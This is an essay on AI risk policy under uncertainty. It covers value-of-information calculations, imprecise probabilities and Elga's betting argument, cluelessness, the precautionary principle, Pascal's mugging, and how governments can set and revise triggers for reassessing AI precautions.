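Someone who first learned the true risk would do nothing if it was 1% and act if it was 20%. This would save an average of 2 compared with acting now, which is the value of the information. Waiting is worth it only if the loss from delay is smaller than that.

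One drawback of delay is that the disaster may happen in the meantime. If the danger is spread evenly over ten years, each year of waiting exposes people to a tenth of it. If the total risk is 20%, the expected loss from waiting is 2 a year. If the risk is only 1%, waiting adds no loss, because a person who knew the truth wouldn't have taken the precaution anyway. The average loss across the two cases is therefore 1 a year, and after two years it equals the whole benefit of learning the truth.

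Imperfect evidence is also worth less than knowing the true risk. Suppose a study distinguishes a 1% risk from a 20% risk with 80% accuracy. If it points to the lower risk, the higher one still has a one-in-five chance of being correct, so the probability of the loss is 4.8%. That is just below the threshold, so the study is worth only 0.1. A study with 75% accuracy would be worth nothing, even if it were free and instant, because the precaution would be worth taking whatever the result.

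The adversarial collaboration between people concerned about AI and sceptics is a more realistic case. The organisers give two examples of informative questions, and no answer to either would move the concerned participant's estimate below 5% or the sceptic's above it. Neither person therefore has a reason to wait for the answer before deciding on this precaution, although several such answers together might change their minds.

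People who want to delay a decision should be able to say what they expect to learn, when they will learn it, which result would change their choice, and what the downsides of waiting are. If no likely result would change their choice, or the downsides outweigh the value of the information, their caution has become indecision and they should decide now.

People can sometimes act now and keep investigating, however. Say they can cancel the precaution later and recover 3 of the 5 they spent. If the risk turns out to be 20%, they keep the precaution and pay 5. If it turns out to be 1%, they cancel, which costs them 2, and still face an expected loss of 1. The average cost is 4, which is better than waiting if delay would cost more than 1. People therefore need less evidence to justify a reversible precaution than a permanent one.

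### Deciding with a range

The calculation assumes that the two risks are equally likely. Someone who thinks the evidence is too weak to support any precise probability might instead have an imprecise credence of 1% to 20%, with no view about which part of the range is more likely. Acting still costs 5, but the expected cost of doing nothing now ranges from 1 to 20, with no average to compare with 5.

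A permissive rule allows any option that is best according to at least one probability in the range. Doing nothing is best at 1% and acting is best at 20%, so this rule permits either. Another rule, maximin, judges each option by its worst case. Here it requires acting, because the highest expected loss from acting is 5, compared with 20 from doing nothing.

The worst-case rule gives a definite answer, but that answer depends only on the highest risk in the range. The rule would require a precaution that cost 19, most of which would be wasted if the risk were 1%. Learning the true risk first has no value under this rule, because in the worst case the risk is 20% and the person pays 5 anyway, plus the cost of delay. Hurwicz's criterion is less extreme because it combines the worst and best cases, weighted by how pessimistic the person is. Under it, anyone in this example who gives the worst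 case more than about 21% of the weight should act.

The permissive rule better reflects how little people know, but it is least helpful when they need guidance most. Officials can cite it to justify either acting or doing nothing. In *Maximal cluelessness*, Mogensen (2019) finds a similar difficulty with "maximality", a permissive rule for deep uncertainty. He argues that the rule conflicts with many of the rankings effective altruists use to set priorities, once people recognise how important the indirect effects of their actions are and how hard they are to foresee.

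### Elga's two bets

Elga (2010), in *Subjective Probabilities should be Sharp*, argues that no rule for acting on a range of probabilities is acceptable, so a perfectly rational person would always have a precise credence. He imagines offering someone two bets, one right after the other, on whether it will rain tomorrow. Bet A loses $10 if it rains and wins $15 if it doesn't. Bet B wins $15 if it rains and loses $10 if it doesn't. The person knows about both bets in advance and learns nothing about the weather between them. Accepting both guarantees a profit of $5, so it would be irrational to refuse both.

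A person with a precise credence in rain never has a reason to refuse both bets. Bet A is worth taking at any credence below 60%, and bet B at any credence above 40%, so at least one is always worth taking. But someone whose credence ranges from 10% to 80% could, under a permissive rule, refuse bet A because the chance of rain might be 80% and then refuse bet B because it might be 10%.

A government can make the same mistake with the precaution if insurance can cover the disaster. Suppose it puts the risk between 1% and 20%. It might refuse to pay 5 for a policy that pays out 100, because the risk may be only 1%. It might also refuse to accept 15 for promising to pay someone else 100 in the same disaster, because the risk may be 20%. Taking both deals would have earned it 10 whether or not the disaster happened, since the two payouts would cancel out.

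Elga considers several rules that would prevent this. One is to act on the midpoint of the range, which is 45% in his example. A ticket that pays $100 if it rains would then be worth exactly $45. Elga objects that if the evidence is too vague to support a credence of exactly 45%, it is also too vague to support an exact price. Another rule would narrow people's credences to fit their choices, so that refusing bet A would leave a range of 60% to 80%. But then people who put on a rain poncho would have to become more confident of rain without learning anything about the weather.

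A third possibility is that anyone who refuses bet A should plan to accept bet B and then stick to the plan. Elga replies that a person who cares only about money has no reason to stick to it, because by the time she considers bet B, its consequences are the same as if nobody had offered her bet A.

Some philosophers accept that a rational person may refuse both bets. Elga gives the example of Isaac Levi, who thought it too rigid to demand that people use the same probabilities for every choice. Others question parts of the argument. In *Should subjective probabilities be sharp?*, Bradley and Steele (2014) consider its assumptions about rational choice too strong. In *Fuzzy Credence as Vague Credence*, Roberts (2013) claims that the argument fails if an imprecise credence is a case of vagueness, like the lack of an exact height at which a person becomes tall.

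The argument also fails against the worst-case rule, as Chandler, in *Subjective Probabilities Need Not Be Sharp*, and several others pointed out. Mahtani (2016), in *Imprecise Probabilities and Unstable Betting Behaviour*, works through the calculation. A person who has accepted bet A will also accept bet B, because the two together guarantee $5, while bet A alone has a worst-case expected loss of $5. A person who has refused bet A will also refuse bet B, which alone has a worst-case expected loss of $7.50. Anyone who foresees this knows that the choice is between a certain $5 and nothing, and so accepts both bets.

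Elga (2012), in *Errata for Subjective probabilities should be sharp*, concedes the point but notes that the worst-case rule can require people to pay to avoid relevant information. Bradley and Steele (2016), in *Can free evidence be bad?*, give an example. Two urns contain ten marbles each. Ten of the twenty are black and ten are white, but nobody knows how they are divided between the urns. A fair coin toss determines which urn a marble is drawn from, and a bet wins 3 if the marble is black and loses 1 if it is white.

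The overall chance of black is exactly 50%, so the bet is worth 1 on average. But once people learn which urn the coin picked, the chance of black could be anything from 0% to 100%, and in the worst case they are certain to lose. Under the rule, they must then refuse the bet. Because they can foresee this, the rule also implies that they should pay any amount up to 1 to avoid learning which urn it is.

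The statistician I. J. Good proved in 1967 that free evidence never makes a decision worse on average for someone with precise credences, since that person can always ignore it. For imprecise credences, Bradley and Steele therefore prefer a permissive rule, which allows people to pay to avoid evidence but never requires them to.

Neither rule is fully satisfactory. The permissive rule allows people to refuse a sure gain, and the worst-case rule can lead them to pay to remain ignorant. Mahtani doubts that planning ahead can fix the worst-case rule. She argues that people with imprecise credences bet in unstable ways, which makes it hard for them to predict their own later choices. She thinks a defence of imprecise credences may still be possible, but that it would have serious drawbacks.

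Elga's argument is useful in practice even if ranges are reasonable. A government that uses the low end of its range to reject one measure and the high end to reject another can end up worse off in every outcome than if it had adopted both. Officials can avoid this by using one working probability for related decisions, even if the exact figure is somewhat arbitrary.

### When a precaution might backfire

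Deciding with a range of 1% to 20% still means assuming that the precaution reduces the risk, and people often disagree about that too. Slowing AI development might give researchers time to make it safer, or it might let less careful developers take the lead. Suppose the precaution lowers the risk by ten percentage points if it works and raises it by ten if it backfires. At a cost of 5, it is worth taking only if it has more than a 75% chance of working. Doubt about whether the precaution raises or lowers the risk can therefore matter more than doubt about p(doom).

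In *Cluelessness*, Greaves distinguishes two kinds of ignorance about consequences. One kind arises when someone helps an old woman across the road, which slightly delays both people and everyone they meet afterwards. These delays can change which children are conceived, and so alter history in ways that matter far more than the help itself. Greaves doesn't think this should trouble anyone, because the help is just as likely to prevent a future dictator as to produce one. The possibilities are symmetrical, so they cancel out in the decision.

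In what Greaves calls complex cluelessness, people have specific reasons to expect both large indirect benefits and large indirect harms, but no clear way to weigh them. Her main example is a charity that distributes bed nets to prevent malaria. Saving children's lives affects the future size of the population, and there are serious arguments both that a larger population would be good and that it would be bad. These arguments are not symmetrical, so nobody can assume that they cancel out. The arguments for and against slowing AI have the same structure.

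Greaves asks why such choices feel so uncomfortable. Under a permissive rule, every option may be acceptable, as it is for a donkey choosing between two equally good piles of hay. A stricter rule would forbid any option that is worse than another under some probability in the range, which can rule out every option. She thinks the most promising account is that there is no fact about which options are permissible, even though the person still has to choose one.

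Greaves notes that decisions about going to war, raising taxes, having children and giving up caffeine all involve arguments that are hard to weigh. Most people accept that such choices need some arbitrary judgement. She writes that someone regularly paralysed by them would seem to have a problem "bordering on a mental illness", and suggests that excessive worry about cluelessness in charitable giving may be similar. If so, the difficulty of weighing every effect of an AI policy isn't a reason to avoid choosing one, since keeping the current policy has effects that are just as hard to weigh.

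In *Bracketing Cluelessness*, Kollin, Clifton and colleagues (2025) develop the common-sense idea that people should set aside the consequences they are clueless about and base their decision on the rest. For example, a regulator might ignore how a testing requirement would affect international rivalry and ask only whether it would catch dangerous models. This makes a decision possible, but it is risky if the ignored consequences are the largest.

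### The precautionary principle

The precautionary principle is a common guide to acting under doubt, but people use the name for very different rules. In its weak form, which governments adopted in the 1992 Rio Declaration on the environment, a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures against serious or irreversible damage. The example fits this weak form, because doing nothing costs 10.5 on average and acting costs 5, so uncertainty about the exact risk doesn't justify doing nothing. In its strong form, the principle forbids anything that might cause serious harm until someone has shown that it is safe.

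The legal scholar Cass Sunstein objects that the strong form of the precautionary principle forbids every option, including inaction. Banning a pesticide may protect wildlife but allow malaria to spread, so a government that follows the principle can neither permit nor ban it. Developing AI might cause a catastrophe, and stopping might prevent the discovery of treatments that would save millions of lives. Sunstein thinks the principle seems to give guidance only because people focus on some dangers and neglect others. He has still defended judging options by their worst case for some catastrophic risks whose probabilities nobody can estimate.

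The weak form avoids his objection because it requires measures to be cost-effective, which means estimating their costs. In AI policy, many of these costs are hard to see, and nobody can count the inventions that researchers never pursued. Sarma and colleagues list compliance costs that favour large companies over start-ups, barriers to open-source development that concentrate power in a few laboratories, and limits on using AI for defence. They also warn that people can use the danger of a catastrophe to justify almost any amount of spending on precautions.

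If delaying beneficial AI added 8 to the loss from the precaution in the example, the total would be 13. The average loss from doing nothing would still be 10.5, so acting now would no longer be worthwhile. Learning the truth first would reduce the average loss to 7, which would justify waiting to investigate if the wait added no more than 3.5. The added loss from the precaution therefore makes investigation more valuable here, and someone who wants to wait may be considering that loss rather than avoiding a decision.

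The benefits of AI can also be a reason to delay it, if the delay makes people more likely to survive to enjoy them. Suppose advanced AI would save a million lives a year. Delaying it by a year would then result in a million more deaths. Counting only the 8.3 billion people alive now, lowering the risk of extinction by 0.012 percentage points would save about as many lives on average, and lowering it by a whole percentage point would save 83 million. If the delay didn't affect the risk, it would only add a million deaths, however high the risk was.

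### Unlimited losses and Pascal's mugging

Some people think extinction would be so bad that they treat the loss as unlimited, which removes any probability threshold for acting. If the loss is 100, a precaution costing 5 is worth taking at probabilities above 5%. If the loss is a billion, any probability above one in 200 million is enough, and if the loss is unlimited, any probability above zero is enough. Cromwell's rule forbids giving any factual possibility a probability of exactly zero. Together, the two ideas would require people to take any precaution, whatever its cost, to prevent any such disaster they could imagine.

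Philosophers call this problem Pascal's mugging, a name that Yudkowsky introduced and Bostrom later used for a dialogue. In the dialogue, a mugger who has forgotten his weapon asks for Pascal's wallet and promises an enormous reward the next day. When Pascal says the mugger almost certainly won't return, the mugger raises the reward until even a one-in-a-quadrillion chance of receiving it is worth more than the wallet. By the same reasoning, anyone who could describe a terrible enough disaster could dictate government policy.

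Treating extinction as an unlimited loss also makes it impossible to compare the expected losses of options that each carry some risk of it. Stopping AI development might have a tiny chance of causing extinction, for example by depriving humanity of technology that could have stopped a pandemic. Continuing and stopping would then both have an unlimited expected loss, even if one were much more likely to cause extinction. Treating extinction as a very large but finite loss solves this, because the expected losses then depend on the two probabilities.

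Another solution is to ignore all probabilities below some cut-off, such as one in 10,000. This stops the mugger, but the result depends on how people divide up the risks. A government with this cut-off would ignore a thousand separate dangers that each had a one in 100,000 chance, even though the chance of at least one happening would be about 1%.

Pascal's mugging is a good objection to someone who argues that even a one-in-a-billion chance of extinction justifies stopping AI regardless of the consequences, but not to someone who argues from a 5% or 10% chance of a finite loss. People routinely insure against house fires, which are much less likely than that.

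### Acting before the evidence arrives

The International AI Safety Report, written by experts led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, describes an "evidence dilemma" for governments. AI can advance so quickly that governments have to consider measures before they have strong evidence of a danger. Early measures may prove unnecessary or ineffective, but if governments wait, the danger may arrive before they are ready. In the example, acting early could mean spending 5 to remove a 1% risk, and waiting could mean facing a 20% risk.

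*AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* rejects using p(doom) estimates to justify restrictions, but accepts that concrete evidence of an existential risk may come too late. It adds that governments have a greater duty to explain burdensome policies when the burden falls much more heavily on some people than on others, as it would if a government restricted the open release of AI models.

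Sarma and colleagues recommend treating forecasts as scenarios to prepare for. Defence planners plan for a war over Taiwan without first agreeing on how probable it is. They ask whether such a war is plausible, serious and hard to prepare for. Sarma and colleagues also want more forecasts of what would happen under different policies.

A forecast can also be accurate but leave out something the decision depends on. Harford tells a story from Kees van der Heijden, an expert on scenario planning, about a company that made mainframe computers. Its planners carefully forecast world demand for computing power but didn't think seriously about whether that power would come from mainframes, laptops or games consoles. They could have been right about demand and still built the wrong machines. Similarly, someone with an accurate p(doom) could prepare for the wrong catastrophe because they didn't foresee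 how it would happen.

Some measures are worthwhile across the whole range of estimates. Suppose a cheaper measure costs 0.4 and removes half of the risk. It saves 0.5 on average if the risk is 1% and 10 if the risk is 20%, so it is worth buying either way. It also makes waiting safer. In the earlier example, waiting a year to learn the truth before deciding cost 4 on average, including the cost of delay. With the cheaper measure in place during and after that year, the average falls to 3.65.

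Sarma and colleagues say such robust measures for governments include hiring technical experts, learning to test AI systems, tracking AI progress and setting up forums for countries to coordinate. Strict short-term safety requirements make sense only if advanced AI is likely soon, while a wait-and-see policy on jobs makes sense only if change is slow. They advise governments to state such assumptions explicitly. Even the robust measures may not be ready in time if AGI arrives within a few years, as the leaders of some AI companies expect, so governments should start with what they can do quickly.

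Yudkowsky thinks humble people act in anticipation of their own mistakes, like an engineer who adds a safety device to a machine she is confident won't fail. A student who says he can never be certain of his answers, and so doesn't check them, has admitted he might be wrong but done nothing about it. Similarly, someone whose best guess is that the risk is 3% might concede that 0.3% and 30% are just as plausible, which makes the average of the three 11.1%. If they then refuse a precaution because 3% is below the threshold for taking it, the concession hasn't affected their decision.

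Expecting to make mistakes doesn't always favour more precautions. Someone who is 90% sure of doom from AI should allow for being wrong by keeping its benefits attainable, for example by preferring a temporary pause to a permanent ban.

### Triggers for reassessment

Governments can also decide in advance which events would make them reconsider. Sarma and colleagues suggest two examples: AI systems completing several-week software projects without human help, and AI automating more than half of AI research. Either would require planners to revise the assumptions behind scenarios in which advanced AI is far away.

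A good trigger is an event that would move the estimate across the threshold for acting. Suppose a government would buy a precaution if it estimated the risk at 5% or more. It thinks there is a 90% chance that the risk is 1% and a 10% chance that it is 20%, so its overall estimate is 2.9% and it doesn't buy the precaution. If it then observes something four times as likely when the risk is 20% as when it is 1%, its estimate rises to about 6.8%, and it should act. An event only twice as likely would raise the estimate to about 4.5%, which is still below the threshold. A trigger for this decision must be at least 2.4 times as likely when the risk is 20% as when it is 1%, so a striking event that is almost equally likely in both cases is a poor trigger.

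One objection is that people may set triggers too late. If an AI ability doubles every six months, a law that takes two years to pass will take effect when that ability is sixteen times what it was at the trigger. Sarma and colleagues think that economic policy can mostly respond to observed changes in jobs and wages, but that governments should start building retraining programmes and better unemployment insurance before large numbers of people lose their jobs, because these take years to build. For security, they want governments to respond when tests show a dangerous ability, before the company puts the model on sale.

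Triggers can also go out of date. In early 2026, Sarma and colleagues named FrontierMath, a set of very hard math problems, as a test on which AI remained well below expert level. By September, QbitAI had reported that GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on the hardest tier and that Epoch AI, which runs the test, had declared that tier saturated. A government that reviewed its triggers once a year could have missed the whole change.

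Another objection is that people may rewrite a trigger when AI reaches it. Pausing at a threshold would hurt the company that promised to do it, so the company has a reason to decide that the test was flawed or the threshold too low. Sometimes this will be true, so outsiders can't easily tell an honest correction from an excuse. METR and Anthropic have already disagreed about whether Anthropic's models had crossed one of the company's own early-warning thresholds.

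Sarma and colleagues recognise that AI systems have passed professional examinations and beaten tests that their designers expected to last for years, yet no single achievement led to a dramatic change in policy. They conclude that triggers should prompt a reassessment rather than commit anyone to a specific response, because the right response depends on circumstances nobody can fully predict. That is a good argument against permanent laws that take effect automatically. But a government that has promised only to reassess can keep reassessing indefinitely, asking for more evidence each time.

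A better compromise is to make only a temporary response automatic. When an independent tester finds that AI has reached the trigger, a limited precaution would begin immediately and last for a fixed period, such as six months. During that time, officials would have to publish their reasons for extending it, replacing it or letting it end. OpenAI's "cannot rule out" rule similarly applies precautions before the argument is settled. If the trigger was a mistake, an unnecessary precaution would have been in place for six months. People who still want more evidence could collect it during that period.
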